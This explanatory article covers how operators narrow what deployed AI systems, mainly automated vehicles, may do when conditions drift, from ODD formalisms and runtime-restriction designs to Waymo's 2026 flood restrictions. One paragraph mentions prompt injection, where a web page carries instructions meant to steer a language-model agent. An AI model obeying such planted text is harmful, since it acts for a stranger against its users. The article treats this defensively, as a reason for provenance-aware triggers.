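# Narrowing what a deployed AI system may do when conditions leave its tested range

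## What it means to narrow a system's permitted domain

In April 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo barred its driverless cars from certain faster roads when heavy rain might flood those roads. The fleet stayed in service under the narrower limits. Waymo reported the change to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls on operation and changes to the cars' maps to impose the limits.

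Operators of other AI systems can likewise keep a system running when conditions leave its tested range, but limit where it may go, whom it may serve or which actions it may take. A hospital might keep using a program that reads X-rays, but only for images from machines on which staff have checked it. A company might let a language-model agent (a chatbot that can also operate software) keep reading documents but remove its ability to send mail. A system's *permitted domain* is the set of places, conditions, users and actions open to it at a given moment. A *restriction* shrinks that domain, leaving some of the service running or, at the extreme, none.

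A restriction is based on the system's *validated range*, the set of conditions for which test or field evidence shows that the system performs acceptably. *Drift* is any change in conditions, gradual or sudden, that moves the system towards or past the edge of that range.

### Checking conditions against a design

The standard term for a system's limits, *operational design domain* (ODD), comes from automated driving. When engineers design a vehicle, they fix its ODD, the set of conditions it is designed to operate under, such as road types, speeds, weather, time of day and area. The term is now entering road law. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather,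 lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A description in ordinary language leaves room for dispute over whether a given moment falls inside it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the idea in exact form. Begin with attributes, each of which takes values of a certain type. Road type may be motorway, regional or rural; the presence of a pedestrian is true or false; speed is a number. All possible combinations of values together make up the *operational domain*, the surroundings that a vehicle might meet. A *statement* compares one attribute with one value, and a *specification* joins statements with "and". Shakeri's example has three:

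(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of combinations of conditions that make the specification true. *ODD monitoring* means checking whether the specification holds for the vehicle's current sensor readings. A car doing 50 km/h on a motorway with nobody on foot is inside its ODD. If a stranded motorist gets out and walks along the hard shoulder, one statement in the specification becomes false and the car is outside its ODD, even though its speed and road have not changed.

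The notation also makes plain what a restriction does. Shakeri's grammar allows "not" as well as "and", so an operator worried about floods could add a clause:

specification ∧ ¬(heavy rain ∧ fast road)

An added clause can only remove combinations of conditions from the permitted domain. This is a large part of the appeal of narrowing, because the operator needs no new evidence about the conditions that remain, since the system was already working in them. Shakeri mentions restricted regions of this kind only as future work.

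The check depends on what the vehicle can measure. If a car has no smoke detector, to use Shakeri's example, no statement about smoke will ever turn false. Designers also have to decide how to treat conditions that a specification omits. Shakeri adopts a "permissive" assumption, under which a specification that omits road type allows every road type. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD, an industry standard for writing computer-readable ODDs, has a permissive mode that includes whatever the specification omits and a restrictive mode that excludes it. Restrictive mode is more cautious, but it helps only if the vehicle can detect the unlisted condition.

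### From trigger to restoration

A restriction is part of a five-step cycle that starts from the validated range. If the evidence for that range is weaker than the operator thinks, the system may be failing well before anyone considers restricting it.

The *trigger* is the signal and the rule that together decide when a restriction starts, such as a rain gauge and a threshold, or a storm forecast and a duty manager. A trigger can produce a *miss*, where an unsafe condition sets off no restriction, or a *false alarm*, where conditions do not warrant the restriction. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the equivalent errors for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network got about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images wrong. The researchers added three monitors.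 One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path in the ODD, one compared the picture's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images, and one looked for unusual values inside the network. Together the monitors stopped about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all the images even though the network had read them correctly.

Timing is also difficult because a reading that hovers around its limit can switch a restriction on and off every few seconds. Shakeri leaves to later work how to treat the intervals when a statement does not hold.

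The restriction has to remove the hazard and little else. An operator can restrict the wrong condition, for instance by barring a car from driving at night when it is low sun that blinds its camera, or can make the restriction so broad that people lose service with no gain in safety. The restriction may also fail to reach the machines. Waymo owns all 3,791 cars in the flood recall and applied the new limits to all of them on a single day, according to NHTSA. A manufacturer has less control when its customers own the product and can delay an update.

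A restriction often takes effect while the system is in the middle of a task. The *fallback* is what the system does with that task: stop, leave the area or hand over to a person. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes two fallbacks for an automated vehicle. Either a human safety driver takes over, or the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, often a controlled deceleration, to reach a stable state called a minimal risk condition. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which the timing of the manoeuvre and the manner of stopping affected how safe the outcome was, and concludes that engineers should not treat a vehicle after a fault as simply working or not working. A stop that protects the car can still disrupt the traffic behind it. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*,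 reported that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026.

The last part of the cycle is the *restoration rule*, the condition under which the operator lifts the restriction. Some rules depend on the surroundings, so that a road closed for rain reopens when the rain has passed. Others depend on a finding about the system. After Waymo's cars had entered freeway construction zones and driven through them at speed, the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A rule can fail by lifting the restriction while the hazard is still there. And if nobody has written down what would count as a resolution, a temporary limit can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

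### Neighbouring practices

A restriction is a limit that the operator can impose and lift while the system is in use. It applies within the system's *fixed limits*, which designers set before launch and which do not respond to events. For example, in 2021 Mercedes-Benz won German approval for a system that was to drive by itself in heavy traffic, on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h. That speed ceiling was a fixed limit and applied every day.

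*Full shutdown* is the extreme case. Campbell reports that Waymo responded to the San Francisco jams by pausing service throughout the city. Within Waymo's whole network, this was only a restriction, since the other cities stayed open, but for riders in San Francisco it was a full shutdown.

Retraining a model or rewriting other software changes what the system can do but not its permitted domain, at least until someone has tested the new version. The trade outlet TTNews reported that Waymo was still working on additional software safeguards against flooding when its road limits were already in force. The limits took a day and the lasting repair took longer, which is the usual reason for having both. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) illustrates the difference with a network of battery-powered sensors. As radio interference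 rises, an operator can increase the transmitting power and stay within the ODD, but the batteries then last one to three years, compared with five to eight at the lowest setting. The design allows at most 30 packets of data a second, and reaching 40 may require a new mechanism. Weyns and Andersson call this change evolution because it expands the ODD. Unlike a restriction, such an expansion needs new evidence.

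*Declining a single uncertain input* is a smaller step than any of these. When the monitors around the runway detector reject one picture, they check the next one separately, and the aircraft may still land in the same places. A restriction, by contrast, applies to inputs that have not arrived yet, so a road the operator has closed for rain stays closed even to a car that would have got through. A long run of rejected pictures is a reasonable trigger for a restriction, such as telling the crew to stop relying on the detector on that approach.

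### What drifts

Most obviously, conditions leave the tested range when the environment changes, such as when rain sets in, roadworks appear, or a hospital begins to admit a different mix of patients. The system itself can also be impaired by mud on a lens or a failed part, even in perfect weather. And even when the surroundings are ordinary and the hardware is sound, the content the system reads may be untrustworthy because somebody has tampered with it.

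In a further experiment, Dario and colleagues simulated weather, lighting and equipment faults by corrupting the runway images with fog, excess brightness, two kinds of blur and random noise, each at three strengths. The records of the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same, so the check against the approach path could not detect any of these changes. The network's error rate rose from 20% to 29% in the thickest fog and to 82% under the heaviest noise. The monitor that compared image properties with the training data rejected every image under the heaviest noise, which seems right. It also rejected about 95% of the images in thick fog, although the network still read most of them correctly.

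This kind of monitor can detect that an image is abnormal without identifying the cause, but the right response depends on the cause. Fog affects every aircraft on the approach, while a noisy camera affects only one. An operator who cannot tell which problem it is may ground a fleet because of one bad camera, or send one aircraft for repair while the others keep flying into fog.

Tampering is harder to detect than changes in weather or hardware. Dario and colleagues mention adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to mislead a model without a human viewer noticing. For a language-model agent, the alteration can be plain text, such as a web page with instructions that its author hopes the agent will follow. Checks on weather and hardware can't catch this. The relevant change is in who wrote the input, so a trigger for narrowing the domain has to use information about where the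 input came from.

### Why the edge of the validated range is uncertain

The operator usually has only an estimate of the validated range, though the discussion so far has treated it as known. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and says that testers need only cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Even twenty attributes with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations, and real attributes such as rainfall are continuous.

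Experts usually write the ODD early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often state sensible ranges for single parameters, but that interactions between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather. For example, a safe landing speed depends on wind and visibility together. A table with separate rows for wind and visibility won't capture this, and neither will tests that vary them one at a time.

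Machine learning makes the problem harder because engineers tend to use it where they cannot write a full specification. Weyns and Andersson point out that testing provides assurance for the tested parts of the operational design domain (ODD), but a neural network will also produce answers for inputs unlike its training data, and it may be impossible to guarantee their precision. They add that every computing system has an ODD, whether or not anyone has written it down. An operator can therefore take a system outside its ODD without knowing that it has one.

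The runway study shows that a stated ODD, which records the conditions engineers intended for a system, can differ greatly from the conditions in which the system performs well. Dario and colleagues wrote a definition that required, among other things, clear daylight and no fog or rain. Their dataset held no record of the weather, so the monitor could check only position and attitude. Just 64% of the 12,212 images supplied for training passed this partial test, and the researchers discarded the rest before they trained the network. In the main experiment, the same test removed less than a quarter of the network's errors, and the others came from images that had passed it.

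Christensen and colleagues propose to draw the boundary from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. A new condition *x* has an affinity to each anchor, near 1 when they are close and falling towards 0 with distance, and the separate affinities combine into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If the score reaches a set threshold, *x* counts as inside the domain. The method can pick up interactions that no expert thought to write down. The boundary is partly a matter of choice, because the threshold depends on how often the designers will accept excluding a good condition. Conditions far from anything on record fall outside by default, which is prudent, though the system might have coped with them.

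### Trigger, granularity and user cost

An operator who narrows a permitted domain is therefore working from a boundary that is partly a guess. The operator must choose a trigger, which means deciding which signal to watch, whether a machine or a person acts on it, and how much evidence is enough. The operator must also choose the granularity, or how much to restrict at once. Waymo could have closed one road, a class of roads, a city or the entire map, and a firm worried about an agent's email could block one recipient or all outgoing mail.

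The remaining choice is how much *user cost* to accept, meaning the burden on people who rely on the system, whether lost service, delay, extra approvals or a worse substitute. Engineers sometimes measure part of this. The runway monitors wrongly rejected 31% of images, which Dario and colleagues call an availability cost. They judge that such monitors still make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

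## A vehicle design that recomputes its own limits: the restricted operational domain

An operator who narrows a fleet's permitted domain usually does so from outside the vehicles, using a weather forecast or a run of incident reports. In a 2018 conference paper, *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada proposed that a car's own software should narrow the domain, and do so again whenever part of the car degrades. In a master's thesis finished the same month, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell (2018) wrote that the aim was to keep as much of the car's function as possible after a failure.

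They call the narrowed domain the *restricted operational domain* (ROD), the part of the ODD that the car can still handle in its present state. As parts fail, the ROD shrinks but the ODD stays as the designers wrote it.

A car that cannot recompute its limits after losing a sensor must either carry on as if nothing had happened or stop, and stopping has its own dangers. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier study in which several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and concluded that the manoeuvre could not count as safe. A car that can continue on slower roads avoids some of these stops.

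### From a fault report to a driving mode

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the Waterloo architecture as two layers. The lower layer, called the system layer, drives the car, while the upper layer supervises it in four steps.

*Health monitors* report the state of the car's parts. In Colwell and colleagues' example, as retold by Brettin and colleagues, a sensor fault shortens the distance at which the car can detect things. The *ROD manager* then turns that report into limits by removing the conditions in which the car would need the lost range. It can do this only if engineers recorded during development what sensor performance each driving function needs. The design therefore relies on traceability, a documented chain linking each requirement to the part of the ODD that depends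 on it.

Next, the *ROD monitor* checks whether the car is currently inside the limits. This is a separate job because both the limits and the driving conditions can change. A sensor can fail while the car is on a motorway, which puts the car outside its ROD although the road has not changed. Or a car whose sensor failed an hour earlier can reach the slip road to a motorway that its ROD now excludes. Last, the *system supervisor* selects the driving mode, such as a degraded mode or an emergency manoeuvre.

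The same fault can therefore lead to different responses depending on the road. A car with a shortened detection range may be able to finish its trip on a quiet residential street, but on a motorway it has to exit or stop.

### What Waterloo built, and what it left open

Colwell implemented the design as a proof of concept on the university's research vehicle. Czarnecki, one of the 2018 paper's five authors, calls the vehicle's software Autonomoose in his lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. Colwell also wrote a tool that extracts a map of the vehicle's software from the Robot Operating System, a common framework for connecting the programs that run a robot. Such a map helps with the manager's task because a report that one part has failed is of little use until engineers know what else depends on that part.

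The thesis concludes that the approach is viable and that it moved the vehicle closer to Level 4, the grade of automation at which a car handles its own failures inside its ODD. This result concerns feasibility, and measuring how often such a system restricts the vehicle too late or rules out roads unnecessarily would require testing it under many faults.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the 2018 paper left a large problem to future work, namely how to pass the restrictions to the algorithms that plan and steer. A supervisor that can only switch modes is too coarse. If a car can no longer detect what is behind it, it should stop changing lanes and otherwise drive as before, and only the planning software can make that adjustment.

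Nolte and colleagues put this in terms of sets of actions. Let A_env be the actions that the surroundings allow, and A_int the actions that the car's own condition allows. The car may choose only from the actions in both:

A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

They illustrate the restricted operational domain with a car that can no longer detect what is behind it and is due to go straight on at a junction. It can still detect every arm of the junction and the cyclist riding beside it, so the fault has little effect on its trip. They add that planning decisions can take seconds, which is too slow to handle critical errors, and argue that a car needs both a planner that stays within the current limits and a faster fallback layer beneath it.

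### How far a car can see limits how fast it may go

A single physical rule is enough to show how a manager might turn a fault into a list of closed roads. A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. Czarnecki's slides list this among the basic requirements for safe driving, under the name *assured clear distance ahead*. Let *v* be speed, *t* the time before the brakes act, *a* the deceleration and *d* the sight distance. Then

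v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car with a sight distance of 100 m may travel at about 27 m/s (97 km/h). If a fault cuts the sight distance to 40 m, the limit falls to about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). The speed limit falls by only 42% when the sight distance falls by 60%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

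Suppose the operator lets the car use a road only if it can drive at the speed limit, since a slow car on a fast road is a hazard. On a network with limits of 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110 km/h, the car may use every road except the 110 km/h ones before the fault. After the fault, it may not use the 70 and 90 km/h roads either. The passenger may still get home by a longer route through town.

A different operator might keep the 70 km/h roads open and cap the car at 56 km/h. Whether this finer restriction is safe depends on the traffic, which the formula leaves out. The formula also assumes that whatever lies ahead is standing still. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car uses part of the same clear distance. If each car has half of the 40 m, the limit is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

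Sight distance depends on the road as well as the sensor. Czarnecki's slides show crests, curves and junctions reducing it. A manager that used only the sensor's rated range would still allow the car on a hilly 50 km/h road where sight distance is 25 m at the top of each rise.

### The German Aerospace Center's adaptive version

In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (AODD), a two-page abstract from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Mut, Sauter and colleagues similarly object that the ordinary ODD only distinguishes between inside and outside, with no procedure for a car that is partly impaired. They define the AODD as the set of conditions under which the impaired system is designed to operate. When something degrades, the car has to find adapted limits quickly enough to keep driving. If it finds none, it may have to fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre.

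Their example is a car whose brakes have lost some of their force. The car can lower its top speed or keep a larger gap to other traffic. Under the stopping rule, if deceleration falls by half, to 2.5 m/s², a car that can see 100 m may travel at up to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The table also includes the case where both faults occur together.

| State of the car | Sight distance | Deceleration | Highest speed | Speed limits of roads still open |
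|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 m | 5 m/s² | 97 km/h | 30, 50, 70, 90 |
| Shortened sight | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 56 km/h | 30, 50 |
| Weak brakes | 100 m | 2.5 m/s² | 72 km/h | 30, 50, 70 |
| Both faults | 40 m | 2.5 m/s² | 43 km/h | 30 |

The last row shows how a design that stores one set of limits per fault can fail when two faults occur together. Either fault alone leaves the 50 km/h roads open, so a manager that applied both sets and used the stricter limit would allow 56 km/h. At that speed, the car with weak brakes needs about 64 m to stop but can see only 40 m ahead.

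The DLR abstract and the Waterloo design share the idea that a damaged car can keep operating in a smaller domain. The Waterloo design specifies the mechanism, with a named component for each step, and has been implemented on a vehicle. Mut and colleagues do not specify a mechanism, but they are more explicit that the adjustment can change how the car drives, such as its following distance, as well as where it may go. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Brettin and colleagues also summarise, instead split the ODD beforehand into *micro-ODDs*, such as steady driving at 50 km/h on a dry road or driving on ice, and give each its own driving behaviour. Tonk and colleagues have since applied both the Waterloo idea and the micro-ODD to remotely driven trains.

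The DLR definition does not settle whether the adapted conditions must be tested in advance. "Designed to operate" suggests that engineers choose and test them beforehand, but a real-time search for suitable limits could end on a combination that nobody has tested. Testing matters more after a fault than when an operator closes a road for rain, because the car itself has changed. After a brake fault, the healthy car's record on 50 km/h roads is no longer evidence about how the faulty car will perform on them. Narrowing the limits after a fault therefore requires evidence gathered with the fault present.

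How much evidence is needed depends on what the car still has to do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* distinguishes a car that must keep driving in a degraded state from one that only has to reach a safe stop, and notes that the two may need different remaining capabilities. It also describes the operational design domain (ODD) as moving from a static description towards an input for monitoring and fallback decisions.

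### Learning the limits from data

Both designs require someone to know the limits. Engineers can calculate braking limits from physics, but no formula gives the amount of fog at which a neural network stops recognising pedestrians, so they have to find that out by testing.

In another Waterloo thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) did this in simulation. Sun tested two imitation-trained driving programs on a straight road and through a turn. The test conditions included cloud, rain and fog, each at three strengths, as well as sunset and night. The ODD is then the set of conditions the program handles to a stated standard, so it is tied to the validated range from the start.

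*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines expert judgement with machine learning for a car that parks itself. Experts list hazards, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace each one back to measurable conditions like light, fog, rain and speed. A decision tree, a program that learns a chain of yes-or-no thresholds, then refines the limits on these conditions using records of simulated drives. While the car is running, a second model uses the current conditions to estimate how likely the object detector is to be working properly and how uncertain that estimate is. A low likelihood could trigger a restriction on what the car may do.

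The printed rules show why a person should read such limits before a car uses them. At speeds above about 57 km/h in rain heavier than 1.84 cm an hour, which is well into the paper's "heavy" class, one pair of rules puts the car inside its domain if the fog value is at or below 2,615 and outside if it is higher. Elsewhere the paper measures fog as visibility in metres, so taken literally, the rules allow a fast car in heavy rain when visibility is poor and exclude it when visibility is good. The scale may be reversed, or the simulation may have included too few drives in those conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance suggest that decision trees could update the boundaries dynamically, but an error like this one is a strong reason to have an engineer approve each update.

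Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, don't use the expert list. Their closeness score can use known bad conditions as well as good ones. Suppose a bad condition has closeness values of 0.6 and 0.5 to two good records. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which could place the bad condition inside the domain. The method finds the record that contributes most to the score, here the one at 0.6, shrinks the region around that record by a fixed factor and recalculates. It repeats this until every known bad condition scores below a ceiling, and the paper proves that the process ends.

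Christensen and colleagues kept neural networks out of the boundary check. A learned detector of unfamiliar conditions would also need training and safety evidence, and in their kind of design process it would need its own ODD. Their method avoids that regress, but it assumes that the labels separating good records from bad are correct. It needs those labels because a log of where a car has been doesn't establish that it drove well there.

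### Faults that nobody foresaw

A manager can turn a fault report into limits only if somebody thought of the fault, wrote a monitor for it and worked out how it affects the car. Much of the engineering in this field starts with a list of possible failures, and a failure missing from the list may get no monitor. *HALO* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for a full-scale autonomous racing car, lists the ways each part of the car's software could fail, with the causes, effects and severity, and proposes types of monitor for the common failures.

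A test can miss the same conditions as the method it is testing. *Safety Diagnostics and Degraded Operational Modes for Off-road Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicles* applies a "reduced operational domain" to military vehicles and checks it in simulation. The simulation used the same fixed set of environmental conditions that the method used to compute the risk of failure, so it could show that the calculation works but not that a condition was missing from the set.

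The best reply is to compute limits from what the car can still do, whatever the cause. In the stopping rule, *d* is 40 m whether the cause is a failing sensor, mist or dead insects. Designers don't have to foresee each cause as long as the car can measure its sight distance. The rule also handles the double fault in the table correctly, because it uses the two measured quantities and needs no separate entry for the combination. Nolte and colleagues report a suggestion by Koopman and colleagues that a vehicle should occasionally carry out "self-characterization" manoeuvres to check its remaining capabilities. One such manoeuvre could be a short brake test on an empty stretch of road.

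The difficulty then lies in measurement. A car can usually measure how hard it is braking, but measuring how far it can see is harder, because an object it failed to detect leaves no trace in its data. Tesla's driver-assistance software, for instance, has failed to detect poor visibility on public roads. When the estimate of *d* is too high, the manager calculates correctly from a wrong number and still allows the car on fast roads.

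One way to catch such errors is to compare the car's perception with an independent source. Sun's monitor checks the lane markings and landmarks that the car perceives against a detailed map. A mismatch serves as a warning whatever its cause, but roadworks that have moved the lanes would also produce one. Czarnecki recommends measuring how novel a situation is while the car is driving, for example with an autoencoder. This is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it tends to reproduce unfamiliar scenes badly. The slides list flies on a laser sensor, a new shape of car and a pedestrian in an unusual pose among the cases such a check has to handle. Novelty is only a rough guide to danger, however, since the runway monitor rejected foggy images that the network had read correctly.

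Autonomoose had a second perception path that used laser measurements, without machine learning, to mark the space around the car as occupied or free. This kind of detector does not need to recognise an object for the car to avoid it, so unfamiliar shapes are not a problem. Its drawback, called the "plastic bag" problem in the slides, is that the car may brake for a harmless bag in the road because the bag also occupies space.

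Building the domain from data gives partial protection, but only against conditions that look unusual in the quantities somebody chose to record.

Nolte and colleagues think full duplication, where no single failure changes what the car can do, is unlikely, mainly because of cost and the physical limits of sensors. Even a car with full duplication would need limits, because it would still have to detect when the road or the weather had left its ODD. They accept that some risk from wrong assumptions about the boundary will always remain, except perhaps in a design so cautious that the car is of little use for transport.

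Brettin and colleagues ask whether the car could stop safely if control were lost, instead of trying to predict the fault. In their example, a self-driving car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who drives it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator has no control and the self-driving system is outside its ODD, so neither can bring the car to a proper stop. The paper therefore proposes a dedicated emergency system and limits the whole domain, for both human and automated driving, to conditions in which that system can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The emergency system's capabilities determine the full domain before anything has failed, whereas the Waterloo design sets a degraded domain after a failure, based on what still works.

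That covers unforeseen faults as long as they don't affect the emergency system itself. However, even a car with no faults has to stay off every road where its emergency system could not stop it safely, although on most trips it would never need an emergency stop.

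## Waymo's flood restrictions, 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water, slowed and drove in, and the flood swept it into a creek, as TTNews reported. In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross.

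Whether this car could have stopped depends on how early it detected the water. At 40 mph, a car that takes 1 second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 50 metres to stop. If a wet road cuts its braking to 3 m/s², it needs about 71 metres. A car can't stop for every wet patch, because most standing water is shallow, a camera shows the water's surface but not its depth, and stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but driving into a flood is dangerous even at reduced speed. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to the lack of any rule that forced a stop for water. Waymo's filing describes the behaviour but gives no cause.

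### A restriction that became a recall

Waymo imposed its weather and map limits on flood-prone fast roads the same day. A map change can close a low-lying road to its cars in any weather, while a weather control closes roads only when a signal triggers it. The filing doesn't list the roads or the weather thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how cautious the limits were.

On 24 April the company's Safety Board reviewed the incident and decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on 6 May. The new limits on where the cars could go served as the interim remedy. The filing defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", and mentions no change to what a car does once it has detected water.

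NHTSA treated the restrictions as a stopgap. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

A simple product shows what the interim remedy could and couldn't do. For any one trip,

P(car drives into flood) = P(car meets flood) × P(car fails to stop, given that it meets one)

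The restriction reduces how often a car encounters floodwater, and software that makes the car stop would reduce how often it then drives in. If the restriction prevented nine encounters in ten, the car would still behave in the remaining one as it did in San Antonio. If better software also made the car stop in nine out of ten of the remaining encounters, it would drive into floodwater in only one in a hundred of the original cases. Without that software, a car had no reliable second defence when the weather trigger missed a flood.

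### Atlanta: the flood came before the alert

On the evening of 20 May, a month after the new limits took effect, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta and got stuck. According to TTNews, the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo monitors those alerts to plan its operations. The weather service issues a flood watch when conditions favour flooding and a warning when flooding is imminent or under way. The Next Web reported that no watch, warning or lesser advisory was in force.

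Waymo's interim update limited where and when its cars could drive, and NHTSA's letter shows that every affected car had it by 20 April. The Atlanta car had the same weakness as the San Antonio car, as Waymo had already acknowledged, and the limits did not keep it away from the water. The Next Web concluded that a software patch had failed, but "patch" is a misleading word for these limits. It also dated the update too late, to less than two weeks before the Atlanta flood.

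The missing alert may be only part of the explanation. Severe storms were crossing Atlanta at the time, and Waymo told the BBC that it also monitored forecasts and live weather. A rule based on rainfall alone might have closed the street. Either Waymo's rule relied heavily on official alerts, or the other signals stayed below its threshold.

The restriction may also have covered too few roads. The April limits applied to higher-speed roads, and neither outlet gives the speed limit of the Midtown street. If it was a slow street, those limits could have left it open even after an alert.

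### From selected roads to whole cities

By 21 May Waymo had halted all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. TTNews reported a stuck car only in Atlanta, so the company seems to have acted in the three Texas cities because of the weather and what had just happened elsewhere.

Press reports give different totals for the cities affected. The four cities above were the new pauses. San Antonio makes five, because Waymo had kept that service closed since late April. Four days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) gave a total of six without naming them. Waymo may have paused another city in between, or Semafor may have counted differently. Waymo had been carrying paying riders in 11 US cities, so even the lower total covered nearly half of them. (In the same weeks it suspended freeway rides in four cities because of trouble in construction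 zones.)

Waymo's move from closing individual roads to closing whole cities follows from the failure in Atlanta. To close only the roads that will flood, an operator has to know which ones they are and when the water will arrive. Closing a whole city can work with much poorer information, since the operator needs to know only that a dangerous storm may reach it, but also stops every trip on streets that stay dry.

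The conditions for reopening probably differed too. Waymo said it would monitor the weather and the roads to decide when to resume service in the four newly paused cities. San Antonio had by then been closed for about a month, far longer than a storm lasts, so the company was presumably waiting for more than dry streets there.

### The Bay Area storm of 18 November

Waymo had already paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of flood risk before the recall. Small (2025), in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*, quoted an app notice that attributed the pause to a National Weather Service flash flood warning. A company spokesperson told Guessing Headlights in *Another Week, Another Pause* that service returned the same day. A flash flood watch lasted until 10 p.m. the next day, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, so Waymo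 was willing to drive under a watch, at least on that occasion.

Waymo tracked the storm of 18 November 2026 for hours and scaled back its operations before it stopped the service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Shortly after 11 a.m. it paused rides across its whole Bay Area service area, from San Francisco down the Peninsula to the South Bay.

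The pause came too late for some cars. One blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was out of action at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) reported several such cars, along with stranded passengers and disrupted traffic.

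Cutting the fleet exposes fewer cars to a flood, but each remaining car is as free as before to drive into one. If, to use invented figures, 400 cars are out and each has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck, the operator should expect two stuck cars, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 200 cars, it should expect one stuck car, but the chance of at least one is still about 63%. A smaller fleet therefore does less damage in total, but offers weak protection to an operator that wants no car blocking a junction at all.

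An operator that pauses service must also park its fleet. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Day Around the Bay* that nearly 400 Waymo cars sheltered at the Cow Palace, an arena just outside San Francisco, during that week's storms. Closing the app stops new bookings at once, but cars already on the road must still finish their trips and reach a safe place through the same weather. If the operator waits until streets are under water, the cars must make that drive in the worst conditions.

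The hazard in San Francisco differed from the one in the recall, which was loss of control after a car entered deep water on a fast road in San Antonio. On a city street, a car that stops short of the water avoids that danger but may block the traffic behind it. A final remedy that only made cars stop would keep some of them out of floodwater but cause traffic jams. To avoid both problems, a car has to recognise the flood early enough to turn off, or Waymo has to keep it off that street.

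The app notice said service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear". It returned the next day, Thursday 19 November, according to KFBK News Radio.

### The pause that began on a forecast

On Sunday 22 November, Waymo announced another pause, starting at 4 a.m. on Monday. It cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air that can bring heavy rain), unusually high "king tides" and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company also said that city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

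Five days earlier, Waymo had kept some cars running until streets flooded. This time it withdrew them about a day before the heavy rain forecast for Tuesday. High-tide flooding was also forecast from Monday, so in some places the pause and the expected flooding were less than a day apart.

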